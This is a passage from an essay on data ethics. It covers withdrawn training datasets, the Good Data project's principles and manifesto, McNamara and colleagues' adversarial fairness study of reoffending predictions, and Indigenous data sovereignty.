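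Of the 65 models, 32 used the same Google version, so these were not 65 independent decisions. The figures may also overstate the harm, because developers who adapt such a model usually replace its original labels with their own. Even so, the repair clearly failed to spread. In a guide to working with datasets, Ciston (2025) suggests that researchers who keep using datasets they know to be harmful do so because the datasets are convenient, familiar or seem to work better. Researchers also need the old version to compare a new model fairly with earlier ones.

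Some derived datasets avoid the worst fault of their source. CIFAR-10, which students and researchers still use to test image models, is a selection from 80 Million Tiny Images. Paid students checked its 60,000 pictures, and its ten categories are ordinary things such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries. The source was withdrawn because it contained slurs, but CIFAR-10 contains none, so there is little reason to withdraw it on those grounds. But a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, however carefully cleaned, still consists of the faces of people who never agreed to take part.

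Models are harder to repair than datasets. Deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without that picture. Peng and colleagues found that anyone could still download models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, sometimes under licences that allowed commercial use, even though Microsoft had released the photographs only for non-commercial research.

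Thiel recommended that companies stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards, because its training data came from LAION-5B. Stability AI, which had supported the model's development, replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset and added filters to its own services. Runway, the company that had released version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users put a copy there.

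Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with customers' photographs. An order like this works when one company holds the model, because regulators cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

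Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to audit. Crawford and Paglen point out that once a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer use it to trace the faults of systems trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues could label nearly all of LAION-400M in 2025 because they had a copy of the images from September 2022, more than a year before LAION took its datasets offline. For Re-LAION-5B, LAION published enough information for people with old copies to find and delete the removed entries. This keeps the rest of the data open to inspection, but it relies on each person with an old copy to delete those entries.

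## The Good Data project and its proposals

In late 2017 Angela Daly, S. Kate Devitt and Monique Mann, three academics at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, began asking what people should do with data. They had spent years criticising how governments and companies used it, and Daly and Mann had also campaigned for digital rights. In *Good Data* (2019), they trace the project to their "frustration and depression" at this work. They realised that they had never offered a positive alternative.

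In *Principles of 'Good Data'*, Devitt, Mann and Daly criticise Australia's lack of an enforceable constitutional right to privacy, its Robodebt scheme, and its 2016 census, whose website failed on census night.

The project opened with an invitation-only workshop funded by QUT's law faculty. It brought together academics from several disciplines and people who had used good data practices. Anna Carlson, who helped the editors at the start, wrote a series of blog posts for the project. The first, *Imagining 'Good' Data* (Carlson, 2018), describes the project's aim as producing policy recommendations and software design standards. Carlson saw nothing inherently wrong with recording what people do online. In her view, data become bad because companies gather, combine and sell them in murky ways, and because few people know what they will be used for.

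If the fault lies in the process, people can fix the process without giving up data. The launch announcement, *Introducing... Good Data*, therefore rejects both the present "Bad Data dystopia" and a retreat to "Neo-Luddism".

### The 2019 book

The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published *Good Data* in January 2019, a little over a year after the workshop. The editors wanted the book to follow its own advice. They made it free to download, because so much research on the subject is behind paywalls, and asked for short chapters that non-specialists could read. Authors could choose review by the editors instead of peer review, which made it easier for people outside universities to contribute.

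The book has 20 chapters, including the introduction, under five themes: manifestos and practices, justice, open and shared data, activism and research, and smart cities and homes. Some chapters are mainly theoretical, while others offer something practical. For example, Maranke Wieringa and colleagues built a plugin for Gephi, a network-drawing program. Because researchers can draw the same network in very different ways, the plugin exports a record of the steps behind the final diagram. Andrea Zeffiro's chapter on social media research argues that a platform's disclaimers do not amount to informed consent, so researchers who rely on them share responsibility for how the platform treats its users.

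When the editors invited chapters, they left "good" undefined to attract authors from different disciplines and cultures. The authors came from five continents, but none came from Africa, and the editors admit a bias towards the Global North.

### The 15 principles

The editors then condensed the chapters into 15 "preliminary" principles in four groups.

| Group | Principle | Subject of the chapter behind it |
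|---|---|---|
| Challenging colonial and neoliberal practices | 1. The people in the data, not those in power, direct its collection, analysis and use | Indigenous data sovereignty |
| | 2. Communal sharing can help communities take part in decisions about data | Data cooperatives |
| | 3. People and groups have access to their own data, for the sake of sustainable, communal living | Household energy |
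| Empowering citizens | 4. Good data reveal and challenge the political and economic order | Critical research |
| | 5. Citizen-led data projects empower citizens | Smart cities |
| | 6. Good democracy needs strong security, online anonymity and encryption | Persecution in Turkey |
| | 7. Open data enable activism | A ranking of governments' openness |
| | 8. Activists must proceed with "good enough data" | Evidence from Syria |
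| Justice | 9. Users can understand and control their personal data | Connected devices |
| | 10. Technology respects relationships between people | Smart homes |
| | 11. Collection and use are consensual, fair and transparent | Genetic data |
| | 12. Measures of fairness and other values are explicit | Predictions of reoffending |
| Good data practices | 13. Data are usable and fit for purpose | The Good Data Manifesto |
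| | 14. Data respect human rights and the natural world | The Good Data Manifesto |
| | 15. Where appropriate, data are published, revisable and socially useful | The Good Data Manifesto |

Principle 3 comes from Declan Kuch and other energy researchers. Australia's electricity market operator publishes each region's power use and wholesale price every five minutes. But Kuch and colleagues write that households with rooftop solar panels cannot get data on the power they produce and use. With those data, neighbours could plan shared energy projects, and the country might move to renewable power sooner.

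Principle 6 draws on A. Sefa Ozalp's account of ByLock, a messaging app. Turkish authorities unlawfully obtained data about its users and used it to persecute dissidents on a large scale. Openness would have harmed these people further, so Ozalp defends encryption and anonymity as conditions of democracy.

Principle 14 includes the natural world partly because computing uses so much energy, and the editors give cryptocurrency mining as an example. Carlson (2018), in *Digital Utopianism and Decentralisation*, had already doubted that spreading data over a blockchain would make the data good, since blockchain enthusiasts tend to forget the ecological damage and who suffers it.

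Not all 15 principles are rules that someone could follow. Principle 5 is a claim about cause and effect, and it is sometimes false, because citizens can lead a project without gaining more power. Miren Gutiérrez's chapter mentions crisis maps built with Ushahidi, a platform that collects reports from the public. Their makers abandoned some of the maps because no community was sending in reports.

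### The Good Data Manifesto

The Good Data Manifesto, by Claire Trenham and Adam Steer, gives the most detailed advice for people who make datasets. It sets five requirements and lists questions to ask about each. Trenham and Steer, two Australian data scientists, had managed very large data collections and worked mostly with maps and other data about places. They write that they are neither ethicists nor privacy experts.

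First, data should be usable. The people who made a dataset should describe why and how they collected it, who funded it, and how large the errors may be. They should store it in a format that many programs can read and attach a licence that clearly states what others may do with it. If possible, someone else should be able to repeat the work and get the same result.

Data should also respect the rights of people and of nature. Trenham and Steer ask whether the data were collected for the present purpose or as a by-product of something else, and whether the people in them could realistically have opted out. A service should normally delete personal data after using them unless the person has chosen otherwise. Storage uses energy and costs money, which is another reason not to keep data that nobody needs.

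The third requirement is to publish the data with a permanent identifier and a version number. If the data must stay private, their owner can still publish a description so that others know the data exist. For example, Trenham and Steer would keep secret the location of the Wollemi pine, a critically endangered Australian tree. They also cite the fitness app Strava, which unexpectedly revealed military sites when it published a map of its users' exercise routes.

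Data should be revisable, because the world changes and records contain mistakes. Users need a way to report errors, and old versions should be archived. Good data also form useful "social capital", which Trenham and Steer use to mean something people can trust and so use to cooperate, such as a reliable weather forecast.

The FAIR principles cover only part of what makes data good. Trenham and Steer point out that results from wartime experiments on people could meet all four principles without being good data. They suggest adding "ethical" and "revisable" to make the acronym FAIRER, though they concede that people may define "ethical" differently.

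The Manifesto hardly mentions machine learning, but its questions apply well to training datasets. LAION's lists of image links, for example, would do fairly well on publication and description but badly on rights, because few of the people in the pictures could realistically have opted out.

### Testing the Manifesto on public toilets

Trenham and Steer give Australia's National Public Toilet Map as an example of good data, calling it a dataset that "meets all relevant criteria". It gives each toilet's location, opening hours and accessibility, and anyone can build an app with it. The map matters a great deal to parents of small children and to people who are incontinent. Continence Health Australia's *PEEK-A-LOO* (2026) reports more than 3.7 million searches a year. In a survey the organisation cites, 49% of respondents were not comfortable starting a long trip without knowing where the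 first toilet stop would be.

The map is useful and raises few privacy concerns because it describes buildings, but it does less well on some of the other requirements. The dataset's official page, the Australian Government's *National Public Toilet Map* (2013), states that most of the information comes from organisations "on a voluntary and ad hoc basis" and does not guarantee that the data are accurate, complete or fit for any purpose. This disclaimer is honest, but it does not describe the errors as the Manifesto requires, because a user cannot tell how many toilets are missing or which entries are old.

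Its dates and totals are also hard to reconcile. The government last updated the page in March 2026 but lists the data as ending in January 2022. The page lists more than 17,000 toilets, while Continence Health Australia counts more than 25,000 on the map. Either the description is out of date or the download is well behind the live map, and an app developer would need to know which.

Licensing is unclear too. The page labels the data with a Creative Commons licence, which lets people copy and adapt material if they credit the source. They must also accept separate terms, which require them to keep their copies up to date and let the government change the conditions by giving notice. Having two sets of conditions creates ambiguity, which Trenham and Steer write is the least a licence must remove.

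Continence Health Australia believes thousands of toilets are still missing from the map. Members of the public add them by hand, and the organisation encourages this with an annual "Great Dunny Hunt" and a prize draw for a $1,000 voucher. If volunteers mostly add toilets in places they visit often, the map will be least complete in remote areas, where travellers may need it most. Boston's pothole app had a similar weakness.

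Trenham and Steer do not expect any dataset to "tick every box", and none of these faults makes the map bad. The test supports their questions, which turned up several specific problems that the government could correct. It gives less support for using the answers to judge whether a dataset is good. The Manifesto has no weights or minimum standards, so two people can agree on every answer and still reach different verdicts.

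### Good enough data and evidence from Syria

Activists often cannot wait for data as complete as a government's. Gutiérrez's chapter borrows the term "just good enough data" from Jennifer Gabrys, Helen Pritchard and Benjamin Barratt, who studied residents measuring air pollution with their own sensors. Even readings that experts may doubt can reveal a pattern clear enough to justify asking a regulator for more monitoring.

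Gutiérrez applies the idea to Syrian Archive, a group that human rights activists founded in 2014 to preserve videos of abuses by all sides in Syria's war. Its staff first save each video in case it disappears. They check who posted it, using a list of about 300 sources whose accounts they have followed over time, and look at that person's other posts. To locate the scene, they compare landmarks, such as a minaret or a line of trees, with satellite images. They also examine the file's metadata and the speakers' dialect, and compare the video with witnesses' accounts. The staff know that many sources are partisan, and they rely on cross-checking the content instead of judging motives.

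The method can produce evidence from very little material. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed nine videos of two attacks on the town of al-Lataminah in March 2017. They concluded that the attacks had probably involved chemical weapons and that at least one had hit a medical facility.

A larger investigation covered air strikes on the city of Aleppo between July and December 2016. Syrian Archive verified 1,748 videos and reported "overwhelming" Russian participation. The UN human rights office, which relied on interviews after the events, blamed all parties but accepted that government and pro-government forces had attacked hospitals and schools. Gutiérrez, in *Good Data are Better Data*, suggests that the difference in language may be due more to the data than to the UN's caution. Comparing the two reports cannot confirm this, because the organisations differed in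 both their methods and their freedom to accuse a government.

Syrian Archive's reasoning about Russia also has a gap, at least as Gutiérrez describes it. The group concluded that Russian aircraft had carried out most of the strikes because rebel groups and Islamic State had no air forces, but the Syrian government did have one. Later in the chapter, Gutiérrez writes more cautiously that the videos reveal "a Russian or Syrian intervention". A count of videos also cannot establish which side committed the most abuses, since the people who film and post attacks are not a random sample of witnesses.

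These problems fit Gutiérrez's view that whether data is good enough depends on what it is for. A verified video may be good enough to prove that a bomb hit a hospital, but not to prove whose aircraft dropped it. She adds other conditions, such as credible sources, room for corrections, and preservation for later use in court. One interviewee told her that the International Criminal Court had used a YouTube video to support an arrest warrant for a Libyan officer in 2017.

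Consent is a harder problem. Some people send their videos straight to Syrian Archive, but others posted them without knowing the group would collect them. Gutiérrez thinks sharing such a video may imply a wish for others to use it as evidence, though she accepts that this "is not a given". Asking first could mean losing the evidence, and the person who filmed it may be in hiding or dead. This is a strong case for copying material from the web without permission, but it depends on the purpose and does not justify a company copying pictures for an image generator.

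### Why the editors object to AI ethics

By 2021 the three editors had turned to artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and religious bodies had published dozens of statements of AI ethics, which mostly endorsed the same few values. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021) object to both the form and the content of these statements.

Most of the statements are not legally binding, so a company can adopt one to fend off regulation, a practice critics call "ethics washing". The editors note that Google announced an AI ethics service after dissolving its ethics board within about a week of setting it up. Making principles binding does not solve this by itself. A 2019 executive order by President Trump bound US agencies to a set of AI principles, and the government then used the order to press the agencies to remove barriers to AI, which the editors call "law washing".

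The editors draw on the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff, who found that the most common values in ethics statements, such as fairness and privacy, are the ones engineers can most easily express in mathematics. The statements often omit other questions, including which uses to ban and how the technology harms workers and the environment. They also set standards for the system without considering its owner. An organisation can use a tool for unjust ends even if the tool is accurate, traceable and fair by every technical measure. The editors propose examining the organisation as well.

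The editors propose four "pillars" instead of more principles. The first is community: people should be able to collectively control and use data about themselves, and AI should help them govern themselves. The second is rights, in which the editors include those of animals and the environment. The third is usability, which means that data suit their purpose and that a community can maintain its own systems, because depending on outside experts would weaken its control. The fourth is politics, which means using data to challenge the existing order and give citizens more power.

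The pillars rest on a mixed moral theory. Some moral facts may be objective (the editors suggest tolerance and openness as candidates), while others may depend on culture. The editors therefore want general standards combined with case-by-case judgments, and they want people to seek out the views of those whom designers usually ignore. This avoids imposing one culture's values on everyone. But the editors give no way to tell which values are objective, which people need to know when a community's customs conflict with the rights of one of its members. They acknowledge that such conflicts can happen but do not explain how to resolve them.

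To put the pillars into practice, the editors use the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's four ways of regulating behaviour: law, social norms, markets and code (the design of the technology itself). They argue that each fails alone. Governments can use law to deregulate, norms without enforcement lead to ethics washing, markets reward companies for collecting data, and technical fixes for bias can distract from whether anyone should use the system at all.

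Law, code, norms and markets could make up for some of each other's weaknesses if used together. The European Union's data protection law already combines law and code by requiring companies to design privacy into their systems, though the editors question how well programmers can translate legal duties into software. Employees can strengthen norms by protesting, as some did at Google and Amazon. Customers can buy products such as the Fairphone, a smartphone whose makers try to use ethical supply chains. The editors expect only "incremental change" from these measures, and write that the best outcome may require replacing neoliberal capitalism.

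### Conflicts, politics and enforcement

The editors admit that openness can conflict with privacy, but in their account of the 15 principles they say the right balance in each context "should be fairly obvious". It is not obvious in one of Trenham and Steer's own examples, the detailed results published by Australia's electoral commissions. Trenham and Steer praise the commissions because the results let outsiders check an election, but they note that a voter who ranks every candidate may be identifiable. Twelve candidates can be ranked in 12!, or about 479 million, orders, and a polling place may have only a few hundred voters. A vote buyer could ask for an unusual order of the minor candidates, then look for it in the published ballots. Withholding the rankings would protect voters from this but prevent outsiders from repeating the count.

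Principle 9, which gives users control of their personal data, causes a similar problem inside a home. Martin Flintham and colleagues warn in their chapter on smart homes that the greatest threat to a person's privacy may be someone they live with. If a couple share a door camera, giving one partner full control lets that partner monitor the other. Principle 10 mentions this problem but offers no solution.

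Another objection is that the editors have built their politics into the word "good". They left its meaning open in 2019, but in 2021 they describe their approach as "politically progressive" and aim to dismantle existing power structures. Anyone who does not share that aim could accept the Manifesto's advice about licences and reject most of the rest. The editors would reply that supposedly neutral principles already favour the powerful organisations that helped to write them. That is a fair criticism of many corporate statements, but it does not make progressive aims correct, and it fits poorly with the editors' promise to tolerate different views of the good.

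Giving citizens more power over data is not always progressive. A group hostile to migrants could collect sightings of migrants from the public and map them with the same tools that aid workers use. The editors can condemn this only by appealing to the migrants' rights, so the rights pillar has to limit the other three. But they do not rank the pillars, and they call the language of rights "limiting".

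The proposals are often too general for someone building a machine learning system. The editors concede that the 2019 book has little on the technical aspects of data. The main exception is a chapter by Daniel McNamara and colleagues, who redesigned a model that predicts reoffending. The 2021 chapter is about AI but does not explain how a developer should get consent for billions of web pages, or whether an opt-out is enough. It does acknowledge that communities that want their own AI need storage, data scientists and access to data, and that few can afford them. Models that anyone can download have since lowered the cost, though a community that adapts one still depends on training data it had no say in.

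Good intentions also don't guarantee a good product. One of the chapter's few examples of AI for social good is DoNotPay, a service that wrote letters contesting parking fines. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case. The usability pillar would have been a reason to demand such tests, but someone would still have had to run them.

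The editors' most useful proposal for machine learning is that good data can mean not collecting data, or not using AI at all. They want people to consider these options before any work begins, whereas many technical guides assume someone has already decided to build a dataset. A developer who followed this advice would have to justify each collection to the people it describes. The chapter doesn't say who would decide if the developer and those people disagreed.

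No one is obliged to follow the pillars or the principles, and the editors, who found the same weakness in AI ethics, never claimed otherwise. Although they worked in or alongside law faculties, they wrote in 2019 that law was not "the solution", and they ended the book's introduction with open questions about how to put its ideas into practice. The design standards Carlson had announced would have been easier to enforce, because a government could require suppliers to meet them.

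There is little evidence that Daly, Devitt and Mann's *Good Data* has been influential. It has been downloaded 2,590 times from the repository of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, not counting copies from the publisher's website. Even a complete count would measure only readership. Testing whether the book's proposals work would require comparing organisations that adopted them with similar ones that did not.

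## How one Good Data study made a reoffending prediction fairer, and at what cost

In the most technical chapter of *Good Data*, Daniel McNamara, Timothy Graham, Ellen Broad and Cheng Soon Ong tried to repair biased criminal records from New South Wales before using them to predict domestic violence. They rewrote the records to contain less information about race and measured how this changed the predictions. The editors' principle that measures of fairness should be explicit comes from this chapter.

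### The original model

The data came from the reoffending database of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR). Fitzgerald and Graham (2016), in *Assessing the risk of domestic violence recidivism*, had already used it to study people convicted of domestic violence offences in 2011–12 who did not go to prison. Their model predicted reoffending far too often for Indigenous people (29.4% predicted, 13.7% actual) and too rarely for everyone else (2.3% predicted, 6.1% actual).

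McNamara's team built a new model to estimate each person's chance of committing another domestic violence offence within two years. They used 14,776 records with 11 features each. Four features described the person: gender, age group, Indigenous status and how disadvantaged their postcode was. The other seven covered the current conviction and the person's criminal history. The model was a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, which the team trained on a random half of the records and tested on the other half.

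The average predicted risk of reoffending was 14.9% for Indigenous people and 6.4% for non-Indigenous people, close to the observed rates of 14.6% and 6.5%. But among people who did not reoffend, the average prediction was more than twice as high for Indigenous people (14.3%) as for non-Indigenous people (6.2%).

Deleting the Indigenous-status column narrowed these gaps but left much of them in place, because other columns act as proxies for race. In 2017, for example, Indigenous Australians were in prison at about 15 times the rate of other Australians, so a column for past prison sentences partly indicates whether someone is Indigenous. Tools already in use have similar problems. *Validation of the Violence Risk Scale for Australian male prison populations* found that the scale was significantly more likely to put Aboriginal men in the high-risk category.

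### How the team cleaned the records

The team trained two neural networks against each other. The first rewrites the records, and the second, called the adversary, tries to work out race from the result. They repeat four steps for each batch of training records:

1. The first network turns each record into a cleaned version.
2. The adversary guesses from the cleaned version whether the person is Indigenous.
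3. The adversary checks its guesses against the true answers and adjusts its weights to guess better.
4. The first network adjusts its own weights to make the adversary guess worse, while keeping the cleaned record close to the original.

The two aims in the last step conflict, and a number called λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. The records hardly change when λ is near zero, but at larger values the first network removes more of the original detail to hide race. The team then trained the reoffending model on the cleaned records alone.

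Neither network is trained on data about who reoffended, so bias in how police record reoffending cannot affect the cleaning. An agency could also clean its data once and pass them to other organisations, which would then find it hard to discriminate by race even if they wanted to. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) had shown in *Provably Fair Representations* that such cleaning can be proved fair by common measures. Defeating one adversary is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better adversary might still recover race from the same records. An organisation that already knows people's race could also add it back to the data.

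### What changed when λ was 10

| Average predicted chance of reoffending | Indigenous, original | Non-Indigenous, original | Indigenous, cleaned | Non-Indigenous, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.9% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| People who reoffended | 18.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| People who did not | 14.3% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 7.8% |

Cleaning nearly removed all three gaps between the groups but made the predictions less accurate. The team measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (2023) describes as the key metric in studies of such tools. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cleaning reduced the AUC from 0.71 to 0.62, so the model lost more than 40% of its advantage over guessing.

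Across both groups, the average prediction for people who did not reoffend rose from 7.6% to 7.9%. (The chapter calls this a 10.2% increase, but it is about 4%.) For people who did reoffend, the average fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, mostly because the average for Indigenous reoffenders dropped by almost half. McNamara's team points out that the potential victims of Indigenous offenders are more likely to be Indigenous themselves, so a change that is fairer to Indigenous defendants could leave Indigenous women at greater risk.

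Whether a lower score helps someone depends on how officials use it. It helps a defendant in a bail decision, but if an agency uses the score to choose which families to support, a lower one could mean less help for people who need it.

The team did not estimate how much extra violence might result. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) estimated this for defendants in Broward County, Florida. If courts had to detain equal shares of each racial group without detaining more people overall, 17% of the detainees would be relatively low-risk, and violent reoffending among the people released would rise by an estimated 9%.

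### Why the measures of fairness conflict

McNamara's team states in two footnotes that these measures of fairness conflict, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, a the average score of its reoffenders, and b the average score of everyone else in the group. The group's average score is then:

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

For Indigenous people in the original model, this gives 0.146 × 18.3% + 0.854 × 14.3%, or 14.9%, as in the table.

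Now suppose a and b are the same in both groups, so people with the same outcome get the same average score whatever their race. If the groups reoffend at different rates, p₁ and p₂, their average scores differ by (p₁ − p₂)(a − b).

If each group's average score matches its true rate, this difference must equal p₁ − p₂, so a − b must be 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0, which only a perfect model can achieve.

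If the two groups' average scores are equal instead, the difference is zero, which requires a = b. Reoffenders then score no higher on average than people who don't reoffend.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of the first result during a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were right, and no imperfect score could have met both sides' standards while the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), who work at the Dutch justice ministry, reach the second result for yes-or-no predictions in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility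 of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They advise officials to compare the groups' underlying rates before requiring a model to select an equal share of each group.

With the cleaned records, people with the same outcome had similar scores whatever their race, but the average prediction for Indigenous people was 6.3 percentage points below their observed reoffence rate. For non-Indigenous people, it was 1.4 points above. Whether this is a fault depends partly on how accurate the observed rates are. The records exaggerate the difference between the groups if police watch Indigenous people more closely, but understate it if violence in Indigenous communities goes unrecorded more often.

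### How much accuracy the team had to give up

The algebra rules out exact fairness on all measures at once, but it doesn't show that a nearly fair model has to be as weak as this one. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if cleaned records look the same in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they contain no information about the outcome. For records that are only nearly fair, they calculate that the information left is at most the remaining unfairness divided by the difference in the groups' rates.

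At λ = 10, the groups' average scores still differ by 0.4 points overall and by at most 0.3 points among people with the same outcome. The groups' reoffence rates differ by 0.081. Within a group, the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders can therefore differ by at most 0.7 ÷ 0.081, or about 9 points. They differed by less than 2 points with the cleaned records and by about 4 with the original ones.

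Some of the fall in AUC was unavoidable, because the original model gained accuracy by ranking Indigenous people as higher risk than others. But the predictions also lost more than half their separation within each group, which the theorem did not require. One likely reason is that the cleaning network was trained without data on who reoffended, so it could not select the details that help predict reoffending. Smola and Smola tested the same kind of adversary on COMPAS and two sets of income data, and most of the fair-data methods they tried also fell well short of the limit.

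Their own method comes closer by using outcome data and applying different cutoffs to each group. A court using it would have to look up a defendant's race before deciding whether a score was high. McNamara's team avoided this because their model doesn't use the Indigenous-status column after training. They gave up some accuracy, partly to avoid relying on race and on police data, and some people will think that worthwhile.

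Elzayn and Goldin (2026) argue in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that making a model less accurate is usually a poor way to make it fair. For yes-or-no outcomes, they add two kinds of unfairness: differences in score between people with the same outcome, and differences in outcome between people with the same score. If a model's scores are accurate for the population as a whole, the weighted total equals its mean squared error multiplied by a number that depends only on the population. A less accurate model therefore has more total unfairness. When they penalised a COMPAS model for the first kind, the second kind grew by more. However, unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in their total, and the total does not reflect that one kind may do more harm than the other.

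### More data and a live trial

Elzayn and Goldin's result suggests collecting more data to make predictions more accurate. Min-Taec Kim and Fan Cheng of BOCSAR tried this in *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18* (2025). They linked records from seven government agencies on 259,160 children and built 415 variables to predict which would have a proven offence before turning 18. The AUC was about 0.8 for most of the ages at which they made predictions.

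The AUC was also about the same for Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal children, and so was the share of flagged children who went on to offend. By those measures the models were fair. But 26% of the Aboriginal children had a proven offence, compared with 5% of the whole cohort, and the models magnified this difference. They flagged roughly 20% to 30% of Aboriginal children and less than 1% of the others. As a result, they wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of all Aboriginal children. At most ages up to 10, the two strongest predictors were being Aboriginal and being male.

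More data made the predictions better than those in the *Good Data* chapter, although the tasks differ, but still left a large gap in wrongful flags. To get that data, the government had to link health, school and child protection records for nearly every child born in the state over three years. The study also shows a weakness in the chapter's measures, because McNamara's team compared average probabilities. An agency usually acts on scores above a cutoff, where a modest difference in averages can become a very large difference.

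Amsterdam tried to correct a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation, and then to use it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the results. Whether the first model was biased against Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch ones (40% against 33%).

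The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation is stressful. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in tests. In a live trial in summer 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias. It also led to more investigations without being much better at finding problems, and the city abandoned it that November.

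McNamara's team randomly split one dataset in half, then trained their model on one half and tested it on the other. Their results are good evidence that cleaning works on similar data, but they can't show that the groups' scores would have stayed equal in later years, when offending, policing or the population might have changed.

### Who should set λ

McNamara's team does not recommend λ = 10 or any other value. They call the choice "a social, political and regulatory one", which their algorithm only implements. Judges already make the same trade-off when they assess risk, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict also applies to human decisions. A judge's priorities are hard to examine, but the cleaned records let anyone see how a given λ affects each group and object to it.

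That is a real gain, but λ is a crude way to express a moral preference. Users can't judge what a value of 10 means until someone converts it into rates like those in the table. Changing λ also affects several kinds of fairness at once, so a court couldn't use it to prioritize equal scores among non-reoffenders over equal averages. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) describes a method that lets users rank the conflicting measures separately, though they still have to agree on a ranking.

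The chapter leaves the weighting to "society" without proposing who should decide on its behalf. Indigenous defendants, Indigenous victims and the police could each reasonably want a different λ.

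## Indigenous data sovereignty and community control of data

McNamara's team tried to make fairer predictions from government records on Indigenous people. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty first ask who has authority over such records. They argue that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and culture, even when someone else collected it lawfully.

### From colonial censuses to data sovereignty

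Governments normally use "data sovereignty" to mean that data are subject to the laws of the country that holds them. In a chapter of the book edited by Daly and colleagues, Raymond Lovett, Vanessa Lee and four co-authors apply the idea to Indigenous nations and tribes. They use a second term, Indigenous data governance, for the power to decide what data to collect, who can see them and how to use them. In their view, communities need this power from the moment researchers start planning a study.

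Indigenous peoples kept records long before colonisation, such as the Lakota's pictorial calendars, called winter counts. Colonial governments later counted Indigenous people for their own purposes. New Zealand's censuses in the 19th and early 20th centuries counted "half-castes" to support a policy of merging the races, and Canada's Indian Act led to official lists of First Nations people.

In the 1990s, a researcher at Arizona State University took DNA samples from more than 400 members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona to look for a genetic link to diabetes. The study found none, and the researcher later used the samples to study schizophrenia. The tribe sued, arguing that its members had not given informed consent to that use, and the case ended in a settlement. Lovett and colleagues write that the Havasupai and other tribes still ban genetics research.

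Better consent forms would have solved only part of this problem. A finding about schizophrenia in a small tribe affects how people see all its members, including those who gave no sample. Technology companies can similarly draw conclusions about a whole group from some of its members' data, as Kukutai (2024) argues in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. Individual rights give little protection to members who shared no data, so Kukutai argues for collective rights.

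First Nations in Canada were the first to turn Indigenous data sovereignty into rules. In 1995 they demanded control of the data as a condition of a government health survey. Their rules are known as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the most demanding because it brings the data under First Nations' own jurisdiction, so their control no longer depends on the government keeping a promise. First Nations organisations now design, run and analyse a regional health survey themselves. OCAP has had less effect on data the government already holds, such as census records.

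In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The declaration includes a right to control traditional knowledge and cultural heritage, but TKRI (2024), a research institute at the University of Waikato, notes that it created no direct means of enforcement. Indigenous scholars and activists have since formed national networks, including Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand (2015) and Maiam nayri Wingara in Australia (2017). Te Mana Raraunga's principles include the right of Māori to own, access, control and possess data about themselves and their environment, and a duty to look after those data.

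Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty often want more data about their communities. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, compared with 16% of the whole population, and the statistics office filled the gaps from other government records. Tribes had long struggled to get data for their own planning, so a trust working for tribal leaders built Te Whata, a platform that draws mostly on government data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used it to find neighbourhoods with low Māori vaccination rates and send help there.

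### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, has applied these ideas to machine learning. The station belongs to five Māori tribes and has broadcast since 1990. It recorded many interviews with elders so that younger people could hear Māori as native speakers used it. About 71,000 people, or 1.5% of the country's population, now speak Māori fluently.

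In 2013 the elders agreed that the station, Te Hiku Media, should put its archive online. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku Media (2022) explains why it built its own platform instead of using a large commercial one. Anyone who uploads material to Google's services, for example, gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which might include machine learning models. The station then found that transcribing the archive by hand took too long, so it decided to build a speech recogniser.

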